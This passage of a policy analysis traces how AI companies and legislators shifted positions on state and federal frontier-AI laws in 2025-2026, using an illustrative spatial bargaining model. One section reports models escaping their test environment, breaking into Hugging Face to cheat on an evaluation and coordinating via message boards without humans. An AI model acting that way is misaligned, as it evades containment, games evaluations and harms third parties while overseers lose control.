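Anthropic supports the same three laws for a different purpose. Terms.Law calls its approach a ratchet, in which each state goes further than the one before. The Illinois law satisfied both strategies because it included audits. The strategies differ in Massachusetts, where Anthropic has supported a proposal to make leading companies hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk. Lawyers also interpret the existing laws differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as close to a national framework,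 while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing patchwork.

Each new state law also changed what companies could expect if Congress did nothing. A developer's safety plan covers its models wherever people use them, so a company that publishes one for California has in effect published it for the whole country. The strictest state law therefore sets a rough national fallback. Suppose, again using illustrative positions, that a firm has an ideal point of 1, meaning it wants almost no rules, and that a federal bill at 3 would replace all state laws.

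| Strictest state law | Fallback | The firm's view of the federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| None (before September 2025) | 0 | Opposes it: the fallback is 1 step away, the bill 2 |
| SB 53, then the RAISE Act as amended | 3 | Indifferent: both are 2 steps away |
| SB 315 | 4 | Supports it: the fallback is 3 steps away, the bill 2 |

Without any change in its ideal point, the firm would have fought the federal bill in the summer of 2025 and lobbied for it a year later. Differences between state laws would also push it toward supporting the bill, since complying with each one costs money. By June 2026, OpenAI (2026) was asking for a comprehensive federal framework and supported preempting state laws on the same risks once that framework was in place.

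The fallback also shifted within each state. Once SB 53 was law, the firm at 1 already had to meet its requirements, so a New York copy added almost no burden. The RAISE Act as first passed would have required the firm to go another step. The firm could therefore endorse the amended version without liking it.

### Accepting SB 53 after the fact

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 before Newsom signed it, but by June 2026 it listed the law among those it supported. The text changed in ways that suited OpenAI between Lehane's August letter and the signing, and did not change afterwards. The higher revenue threshold met Lehane's request to spare smaller developers. He had not objected to any provision of the bill, so there are no objections to compare with the other changes.

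The better explanation is that the alternative to SB 53 changed, from no state law before September 2025 to a series of stricter ones afterwards, beginning with the RAISE Act and its $30 million penalties. Promoting SB 53 as the model became the way to keep other states from going further. Wisconsin employers did much the same with their state's unemployment insurance law in the 1930s. Lehane came close to giving this explanation himself when he told Politico that the question in these states was never whether they would regulate but "what kind" of regulation it would be.

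The law's prospects had also gone from uncertain to settled, so OpenAI risked nothing by supporting it. A company that just wanted to be on the winning side would have supported it too, but would have had less reason to spend effort getting other governors to copy it, so accommodation seems more likely than bandwagoning. New evidence about risk may have mattered by 2026, when the industry was releasing models that could help with serious cyberattacks, but OpenAI probably lobbied Hochul before most of that evidence appeared.

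Google and Meta are harder to judge because neither had taken its own public position on SB 53 that it could later drop. Their trade associations were still opposing the Illinois bill in 2026.

Accepting a law also means obeying it, and in February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). By August OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A wish to hold other states to SB 53 doesn't easily explain that request.

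## OpenAI's change of position in 2026

OpenAI spent most of 2025 trying to limit state regulation of frontier AI, but by September 2026 it was asking California for more. It set out nearly every step in its own letters and articles, so anyone can compare its wording over time and check what happened in between.

### From voluntary testing to compulsory rules

On 13 March 2025 Lehane (2025) sent the White House OpenAI's proposals for a national AI plan, under which companies would work with the federal government on "a purely voluntary and optional basis". Participants would be protected from liability and from state rules on frontier models, and Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example. He counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and complained that they would be easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. In an interview with Axios that week he said the biggest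 risk might be "missing out on the opportunity", and that companies like OpenAI had become "pretty comfortable" with how they released their models.

He kept to this line through 2025. While Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws, he wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI supported "the goal of a strong, national approach". *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) interprets the post as a strong hint that the company favoured the ban. In August 2025 he asked Newsom to treat OpenAI's federal and European commitments as compliance with California's rules.

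OpenAI changed its federal position first. Its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, asked Congress to require yearly outside audits, reports of serious incidents and a federal evaluation of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would evaluate the models. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it ran late the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI still wanted Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks. In 2025 it had offered voluntary testing in return for preemption, and now it was offering compulsory rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, also read the proposal as an exchange and thought it might be the minimum workable deal if the details were good.

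OpenAI also said in the blueprint that the law should not give companies blanket protection from liability. Earlier in the year it had backed the Illinois bill that came close to giving that protection.

Its view of the states had moved less. On 15 July Lehane wrote that states should not "conduct highly technical reviews that are better handled by federal experts". Four further steps followed within nine weeks:

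- On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.
- On 28 August it wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119, a bill on children's use of chatbots.
- On 9 September it endorsed SB 1119 again, together with SB 813, AB 1405 and AB 1864, and called for mandatory national rules.
- On 15 September it backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on frontier AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

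In late July two OpenAI models escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they were looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the models had also worked together through message boards, without any human involved. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. OpenAI then announced that Astra, an upcoming model, had crossed the company's threshold for the ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks unaided, and paused some internal work on it.

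*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily, because the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules. OpenAI's June blueprint had a similar gap. It asked for reports of critical incidents "involving deployed models", which would not have covered two models still under test. In August OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. In September it added that companies should have to tell the victims promptly in writing. OpenAI changed its wording exactly where the incident had exposed a gap, which is the best sign in the record that events changed its mind.

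The reason OpenAI stressed in September is less convincing. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that the company was now supporting some of the four California bills that it had not endorsed before, "in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". He cited Astra, early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, and an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". But OpenAI was already forecasting roughly this kind of progress when it asked for voluntary rules. In the March 2025 submission, Lehane wrote that computers now beat humans on a new benchmark within one to two years, down from twenty, and that he saw no reason for the advances to stop. OpenAI was probably surprised instead that it could not contain its own models, since it had said it was comfortable with how it handled them.

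The company had other reasons to look responsible that summer. It was planning a share offering, and Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the request could help it show investors and regulators that it favoured safe development. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who took his own life in 2025, were suing it, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. Forty-two state attorneys general had written to the major developers about chatbots that flatter and mislead their users. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) described legislators as under pressure to act and reported that OpenAI had hired three more people to work on state policy. These pressures would have pushed the company in the same direction as the break-in, at about the same time.

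### What OpenAI obtained in Adam's Law

SB 1119, which its sponsors named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, regulates companion chatbots that children use. OpenAI first sought rules on this subject through a ballot measure that would have bypassed the legislature. It proposed the measure early in 2026 with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Child-safety and civil-society groups objected to the measure and to a company writing its own regulations, and the two partners halted it. SB 1119 then built on the measure's framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Even the trade associations that opposed the bill unless amended, led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2026), welcomed the subject's return to the legislature.

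OpenAI had therefore already said publicly that it wanted a law of this kind, and the dispute was over what the bill should contain. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, negotiated with the bill's authors, and people familiar with the talks told Forlini that the discussions sometimes became heated. OpenAI said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". The table compares the committee's description of the June text with the law that Newsom signed on 10 September, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

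| Subject | Text of 25 June | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's memory of past chats | Off by default, with chats deleted within 48 hours | Off by default, but no 48-hour deletion; at 16 and 17, users can resume stored chats, and memory can be on if the company has safeguards |
| Warning parents | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm | For an imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, and the company can offer a direct link to a crisis line instead |
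| Audit reports | Sent to the attorney general | The attorney general can request one for cause |
| Advertising during chats | Companies must prevent it | Allowed if it draws on the current session and not on a profile of the child |
| Companies that bar children | No exemption | Exempt from most duties |
| Time limits, unless a parent changes them | One hour a session, two hours a day | The same |
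| Simulated romance and emotional reliance | No specific rule | Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent both |

Of the changes to the bill, the one on memory most clearly matches OpenAI's wishes. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) called memory "integral" to its version of ChatGPT for teenagers and praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses" of it. It also praised the bill for recognising that AI is not social media, which addressed Lehane's complaint to Axios in March 2025 that state laws treated AI as if it were. The bill still kept its time limits.

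Anthropic also made an identifiable gain. Forlini reported that the company, which does not allow users under 18, had negotiated its way out of the bill. This is a slight overstatement, because the law still requires such a company to check ages or protect every user as a child, and to publish how it does so. Any of the five companies or the trade associations could have asked for the other concessions. The rule on romance and emotional reliance moved instead towards what several children's groups had requested.

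OpenAI got more out of the talks than the employers who had accommodated Social Security, perhaps because it brought its own draft. The bill was very likely to pass. The Senate had approved SB 1119 by 39–0, and LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records Assembly committee votes of 12–2 in July and 11–1 in August. Newsom had vetoed a stricter chatbot bill in 2025 but promised to help write a replacement. OpenAI's endorsement on 28 August therefore shows little about what it would have accepted if the bill had been in trouble. The changes to the text are enough to explain the endorsement, even if OpenAI had no wish to join the winning side.

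### The other three bills

By 9 September the legislature had passed all four bills that Lehane endorsed. He did not name the ones OpenAI had previously declined to support. By his description, three of the four mainly put duties on parties other than OpenAI. SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent organisations that can assess AI risks, AB 1405 regulates the people who audit AI systems, and AB 1864 requires gene synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards. Only SB 1119, which OpenAI had helped to shape, regulates one of the company's own products.

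The endorsements also came too late to help in the legislature. Webster (2026) reported in June, in *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*, that the sponsors of SB 813 and AB 1405 were working together, so OpenAI could have joined them while they still needed votes. Its support still had some value in September, because Newsom had yet to decide on most of the package and had vetoed SB 1047 after OpenAI opposed it. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that he had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits by 15 September.

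OpenAI's position on SB 813 is hard to reconcile with Lehane's warning in July that states should leave technical reviews to federal experts. In September he repeated that OpenAI would prefer Congress to require such assessments, but said that California could help to build the system until it did. He had dropped only the conclusion that states should stay out in the meantime.

OpenAI's endorsement on 15 September of a bill requiring independent audits was a smaller change than it looked. The company had asked Congress in June for a federal mandate for outside assessment, and Sam Altman had suggested independent audits to the Senate in 2023, although CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes the endorsement as the first time the company had supported such a mandate. Only the backing of a particular bill was new, and Lehane had already praised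 its sponsors in July. OpenAI was also hedging. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported on 14 September that it was still the company most supportive of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, although Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that those talks would let the industry police itself.

### The terms

Lehane attached two conditions to national rules. They should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" that build the most capable systems, and they should not become an indirect way to restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

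The limit to a handful of laboratories is consistent with his letter to Newsom a year earlier, which also asked for smaller developers to be spared. It weakens the suspicion that OpenAI wants rules as a barrier against competitors. Young companies would be exempt, and the rivals covered by the rule, such as Anthropic and Google, can probably comply about as cheaply as OpenAI, so by Kennard's formula OpenAI would not profit from it. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the monitoring OpenAI proposed for SB 53 could become a "moat", because young companies cannot easily pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI said that tightening its own safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura's worry would become serious if legislators later lowered the threshold.

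The condition on open-weight models supports the same conclusion. Free models compete with the ones OpenAI sells, so a company seeking protection from competition would want them restricted.

Together, though, the two conditions leave a gap that Lehane describes in the same article. He expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. National rules that cover a few American laboratories would do nothing about a dangerous model from anyone else. He seems to be counting on defenders using the best models to repair critical systems before that happens. The conditions also help politically, since start-ups and open-model developers have less reason to fight a bill that doesn't cover them.

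OpenAI was vaguer about what a regulator could do to the handful of companies. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists evaluation "gates" before release among the company's requests. Under the June blueprint, nobody in government could have blocked a release at such a gate. In September Lehane went further, writing that governments should set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but he did not say who would enforce them.

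### New evidence, a changed fallback, or the likely winner

| Step | Text | Fallback | Odds | Evidence about risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for mandatory federal rules, June | OpenAI's own proposal | Stricter: two state laws signed, a third close | Rising, with a new White House order and a House draft | Gradual growth in capabilities |
| Asking to strengthen SB 53, August | Unchanged since signing | A tougher amendment was possible after the break-in | No winner to join | The break-in |
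| SB 1119, August | Eased on memory | Ballot measure halted | Very high | Little that was new |
| SB 813, September | OpenAI cited no amendment | Little change | Through both houses | The break-in and Astra |
| FRONTIER Act audits, September | Already close to the June blueprint | More state bills coming | Uncertain | The same |

New evidence best explains the request on SB 53. It can't explain the June blueprint or OpenAI's support in May for compulsory audits in Illinois, because both came before the break-in. It also has little to do with teenagers' use of chatbots.

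The change in the fallback does explain those earlier moves, just as stricter state laws led the firm at 1 in the earlier example to support a federal bill. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that OpenAI published its blueprint the day after a White House order on AI and in the week that Altman met congressional leaders, when a federal law had begun to look possible. Lehane's September article doesn't mention preemption, but it refers readers to the blueprint, in which OpenAI asks for it.

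The request on SB 53 is harder to fit to this reading. Suppose, on the illustrative scale from 0 to 10, that OpenAI's ideal point is 1 and the strictest state law stands at 4. Raising SB 53 from 3 to 4.5 would leave the company worse off, so it would ask for that only if it expected California to go further without its help, perhaps to 6. It may have expected this, because legislators had just seen a laboratory's models break into another company, and OpenAI's amendment defined the incidents narrowly. But if the break-in had instead moved OpenAI's ideal point to 5, the company would have wanted the same amendment even without the threat of a stricter law.

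Joining the likely winner fits the timing of the September endorsements but little else. The FRONTIER Act did not look likely to pass, since Gold and Wu found no consensus in Congress. OpenAI was also the first major laboratory to ask for changes to SB 53.

The most plausible account is probably that state laws had led OpenAI to support compulsory federal rules by June, and that the break-in then led it to ask the states for more than it had wanted in July. The late endorsements of SB 813, AB 1405 and AB 1864 required almost no sacrifice from OpenAI and add little to either explanation.

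OpenAI's later conduct could show why it changed its position. The clearest test would be a federal bill that sets real duties but leaves stronger state laws in force. OpenAI would lose interest in such a bill if it mainly wanted to escape those laws, but would still support it if it had changed its mind about the risk. If it were only bandwagoning, it should go quiet when a bill stalls. Its November proposal that laboratories agree on limits to capability suggests that it had not gone quiet, although the proposal is not binding.

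California's 2027 legislative session will also test OpenAI's position. The company made its request on SB 53 ten days before the 2026 session ended, too late to have much effect that year. If a legislator introduces the amendment with a broader definition of a serious incident than OpenAI's, the company will have to decide whether to support a rule it did not write.

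## The federal bills of 2026 and Anthropic's leaked draft

By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted three bills that would regulate frontier developers and leave stronger state laws in force. Six months earlier, the leading proposal would have suspended many of those state laws for three years. Bills like these three would best test OpenAI's change of position.

### What preemption bought in June

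On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act with two more members from each party. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents, much as California already required. They would also have had to hire private evaluators licensed by CAISI to judge whether the plan was adequate, which the Illinois audit does not assess. In return, Congress would have overridden every state law "specifically targeting the development of AI models", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office.

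Trahan's office used the softer word "federalize" in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which said the draft would turn the main requirements of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law that state attorneys general could help to enforce. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft made no distinction between federalising a law and preempting it.

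The spatial model shows why companies would have wanted the override. On the illustrative scale, the draft is at 5, a step above the Illinois law at 4. A federal law that overrides state laws sets the rules at its own level, while one that only sets a floor leaves companies subject to the stricter of the federal law and the strictest state law. A firm with an ideal point of 3 gains nothing from a floor at 5. If the states stay at 4, the floor makes its rules stricter, and if they go to 6, it has to meet 6 anyway. With an override, the firm stays at 5 whatever the states do. The same reasoning applies to a Republican who shares the firm's view.

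A Democrat's reasons for agreeing are less clear. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join a preemption bill. But Republicans controlled both houses in June, and the White House had asked Congress in March to override many state AI laws. A Democrat could reasonably fear another attempt at a bare ban like the one the Senate removed 99–1 in 2025.

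Suppose her ideal point is 8. Without a deal, she expects the states to reach 6, but with probability q Congress passes a bare ban and everyone drops to 0. Those outcomes are 2 and 8 steps from her ideal, so the average distance is 2 + 6q. The draft at 5 is 3 steps away, so she prefers it once q is above one in six. The firm at 3 prefers the draft at any q, because the draft is 2 steps from its ideal and both 0 and 6 are 3 steps away. So the two can agree on the draft when q is above one in six, though they want opposite things from the states.

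The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the bill still faced opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had begun advertising in Massachusetts that week to urge Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, and its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". Trahan kept the preemption provision despite this opposition.

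### The FRONTIER Act and the summer's incidents

Obernolte introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with Trahan among its five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would give the regulator's role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need licensed evaluators, but a larger group of companies would need a yearly audit.

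The evaluators would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an evaluator would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of that standard, unless it had reported the fault and the company had failed to act. That would give evaluators a reason to be strict with the companies paying them.

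The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power the June draft lacked. A suspension could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and up to 90 on a full one, and could be renewed only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

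The sponsors also narrowed preemption. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, but they would keep their laws on children and the use of AI, as well as laws that apply to everyone. The official summary does not mention the three-year limit, so preemption may have become both narrower and permanent.

Several critics came to support the narrower bill. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, had called the June draft the best federal framework so far but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption. Capitol Releases, which republishes congressional press releases, carried his endorsement of the narrower bill. Like Anthropic in 2024, he published his objection first and changed his position after the text addressed it. ARI's position changed less. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal,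 but Requires Critical Changes*, it still objected to the override and noted that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, although the June draft had protected them from retaliation.

The sponsors announced the bill on 21 July, the same day OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They had therefore drafted it before the admission. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had backed the draft since June, soon asked for rules on containing models under test and for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). His request for containment rules fits the evidence, because the break-in was a failure of containment.

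Other members of Congress offered smaller bills that summer. Senator Mark Warner proposed testing frontier models before deployment. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how much AI research AI systems carry out by themselves. Representative Whitesides's office described the bill as a direct response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways of slowing such research.

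*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. Their draft combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws, so preemption was still a condition of federal regulation two months after the break-in. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, who had fought the 2025 ban, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on a bill of their own. OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act the same week.

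### The advocacy groups' red lines

On 16 September twenty advocacy groups and five individuals wrote to the Senate's two party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, to state the minimum they wanted from any federal law. ARI (2026) published the letter. The signatories made three demands:

- The government, and not the companies, must set binding safety standards.
- Independent evaluations must be compulsory, including for models that a company uses only internally.
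- Federal law must be a floor that states can exceed.

The signatories wrote that Congress should "not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The groups that signed range from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, also signed.

Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why a bargainer might want to limit its own freedom in this way. If the bargainer cannot retreat without embarrassment, the other side has to move or lose the deal. In the support formula, a public promise raises c, the cost of reversing. If c is high enough, a group will refuse a bill that is only slightly better than the fallback, so sponsors must offer more to win its support. The group risks getting nothing if they don't.

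A joint letter raises c further, because a group that accepts less has to break publicly with nineteen others. But the signatories called the demands "the minimum threshold that we would expect" and did not promise to oppose a bill that fell short, which left them some room to accept one.

One signatory, the technology policy group Public Knowledge, had endorsed the July FRONTIER Act, including its preemption, by the end of August, according to a release on Capitol Releases. A few weeks later it asked the Senate for a law without preemption. The two positions are compatible if it found the House bill acceptable but preferred what it asked of the Senate, which is how most bargaining works. Still, a sponsor could reasonably question how firm the third red line was.

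### What Anthropic proposed

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. The fullest critique, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Both texts require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's draft, however, the evaluators certify themselves, and the Commerce Department never gets the power to set standards for them. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". That seems right, since they would have no licence to lose for doing lax audits.

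The draft would also make it difficult to stop a dangerous model. Commerce would have to petition a federal court with a detailed case separate from any evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator. The court would also have to weigh the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI noticed that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available, and said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

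Anthropic's draft mostly followed the July FRONTIER Act on state laws. It would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 but leave child-safety laws in place. But the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that an order suspending a model would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law.

The draft also does not let Commerce define what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on auditing AI, thought that anyone overriding state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Purser had endorsed the July bill despite its override of state laws, so the complaint is more about rigidity than preemption. It is especially strong against Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark had recently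 suggested that AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year.

The draft goes further than the FRONTIER Act in some places. Hashim credits it with good provisions on companies' security and with ways of handling containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. The summer had exposed these gaps, and Anthropic had disclosed breakouts by its own models. Anthropic had evidently absorbed the new evidence about risk, but it responded by adding to companies' duties while keeping the government's power to enforce them weak.

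### Whether it was a retreat

Anthropic had stated its views on most of these subjects before, so its draft can be compared with them.

| Subject | Earlier position | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a company before any harm | Disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders under SB 1047 (2024) | Only a federal court can block a model, on a petition from Commerce |
| Overriding state laws | Opposed a ban that put no federal policy in place of state rules (2025) | Overrides state frontier laws but adds federal duties |
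| Updating the rules | Wanted regulators to be able to update SB 53 (2025) | Commerce cannot set or raise standards |
| Outside checks | Backed yearly independent audits in Illinois (2026) | Evaluators certify themselves, and the Illinois law goes |

The first two rows show continuity, and the last two show a retreat. The change on outside checks is the more awkward of the two retreats, because in mid-September Anthropic had been among those who feared that the Senate Commerce Committee's talks would let the industry police itself.

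Bandwagoning doesn't explain the change. Strict rules were gaining support in October, so a company that wanted to join the winners would have asked for stricter rules. New evidence about risk was also a reason to ask for them. The remaining explanation is the fallback, which had changed for Anthropic in two respects.

Hashim attributes the leaked draft to Anthropic's desire for protection because it "has been targeted by a capricious executive branch", and Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. Fear of being singled out could lead even a sincere company to support a weak bill. Suppose Anthropic's ideal level of strictness is 5, so that it likes laws at 4 and 6 equally. If an official might enforce the law at 6 against Anthropic alone, as strictly as a law at 10, the law at 4 is the safer choice.

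The fear explains part of the draft. The July bill already gave developers a hearing, a judge and a limit on how long an order could last, so Anthropic's draft mainly changed the order of events. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model could be off the market while the company appealed, whereas Anthropic's draft keeps it available while the government argues its case. Which is better depends on whether one worries more about a vindictive official or a dangerous model. The fear also gives some reason to keep a political appointee from licensing evaluators. But it can't explain why state courts should lose the power to suspend a model, because no state government had been targeting Anthropic.

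The other change was in the states, where Hashim expected stronger laws soon. The National Association of Manufacturers also supported a mild federal law when a strict one looked likely, backing Byrnes's plan against Medicare. Anthropic's defenders could answer that a draft is an opening offer and that Republicans, who still controlled Congress, would accept nothing stronger. The July bill weakens that answer because a Republican had sponsored it, and it included licensed evaluators and emergency orders.

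Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. The promise is welcome but came only after the leak. Kuran's distinction between public and private preferences applies here, because the draft shows what Anthropic was asking for when it did not expect the public to be reading. The company moved back towards its public position once the draft became embarrassing, which is better evidence of the reputational damage from abandoning that position than of what the company wanted. It did retreat, but more on evaluators and rule-making than on preemption itself.

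### Three bills without preemption

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The same day, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and later a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three. The table adds the earlier texts but leaves out the September Senate draft, whose contents were known mainly from press reports.

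| Proposal | Regulator | Evaluators | Power to block a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | CAISI | Private, licensed by CAISI | No emergency power; attorneys general could seek injunctions for violations | Overrides laws on developing models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New Under Secretary of Commerce | Private, licensed, for the largest companies | Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days | Overrides laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
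| Anthropic's draft, October | Commerce Department | Private, self-certified | Only through a federal court | Overrides similar laws and bars states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | New regulator in Commerce | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models | Leaves stronger laws in force |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | New regulator in Commerce | Government staff inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block release | Leaves stronger laws in force |
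| MONITOR Act, December | New regulator in Commerce | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Leaves stronger laws in force |

Schiff's bill is a licensing law, which scores 10 on the illustrative scale. Hashim and colleagues note that it would in effect make permanent the Trump administration's current approach to new models. In September, Schiff had asked for a law putting independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026), so he was asking for more by December.

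Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, in effect letting it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the Act's other provisions would take 18 months to start. The revised FRONTIER Act appears to meet the advocacy groups' third demand but not their first, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

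The model that explains the June bargain also explains why preemption vanished. The summer's incidents made stricter state laws more likely, so a Democrat who had expected state rules at 6 might now expect 7. The November elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January, which leaves the chance of a bare ban close to zero. The Democrat at 8 now expects to end up 1 step from her ideal without a deal, against 3 steps with the June draft, so she won't accept preemption in exchange for a federal law. The firm at 3 wants preemption more than it did in June, because the expected state rules are now 4 steps away while the draft is still 2, but the other side no longer offers it.

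The incidents may also have changed some legislators' policy preferences, but the timing suggests the elections mattered more. The Senate's September draft came eight weeks after OpenAI's admission and would still have overridden state laws, while the first of the new bills appeared about two weeks after the elections.

Hashim and colleagues call the lack of preemption "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". That is partly because Democrats are now leading all three bills. After January, they will still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. If Trump insists on overriding state laws, preemption could return in exchange for his signature.

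Obernolte is not formally on the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. His absence fits his stated aims, because he and his cosponsors had presented the July bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and the new version would allow one. It is only modest evidence of commitment, since staying off the bill also pleases his party's White House, which wants state laws overridden. Trahan changed her position. She kept preemption in June under pressure from advertisements at home, then dropped it once she no longer needed it to get a federal law worth having, and lost her Republican partner as a result.

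Dropping preemption also made room for Republicans who want states to set their own AI rules. Maloy, from Utah, said that the SAFE AI Act "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This was an established position in Utah, whose governor had signed the Republican letter against the 2025 ban. Maloy joined after the elections, when the bill's prospects had improved, but in early December she was still the only Republican on the strictest bill in the House. A member seeking the comfort of a majority would be unlikely to choose that position.

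## Election spending by AI companies and investors in 2026

The AI industry first spent heavily on candidates in the November 2026 elections, which also left Democrats with little reason to accept preemption. It spent mainly through super PACs, political action committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates they back. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic paid into rival networks, so their spending can be compared with what their companies were asking for.

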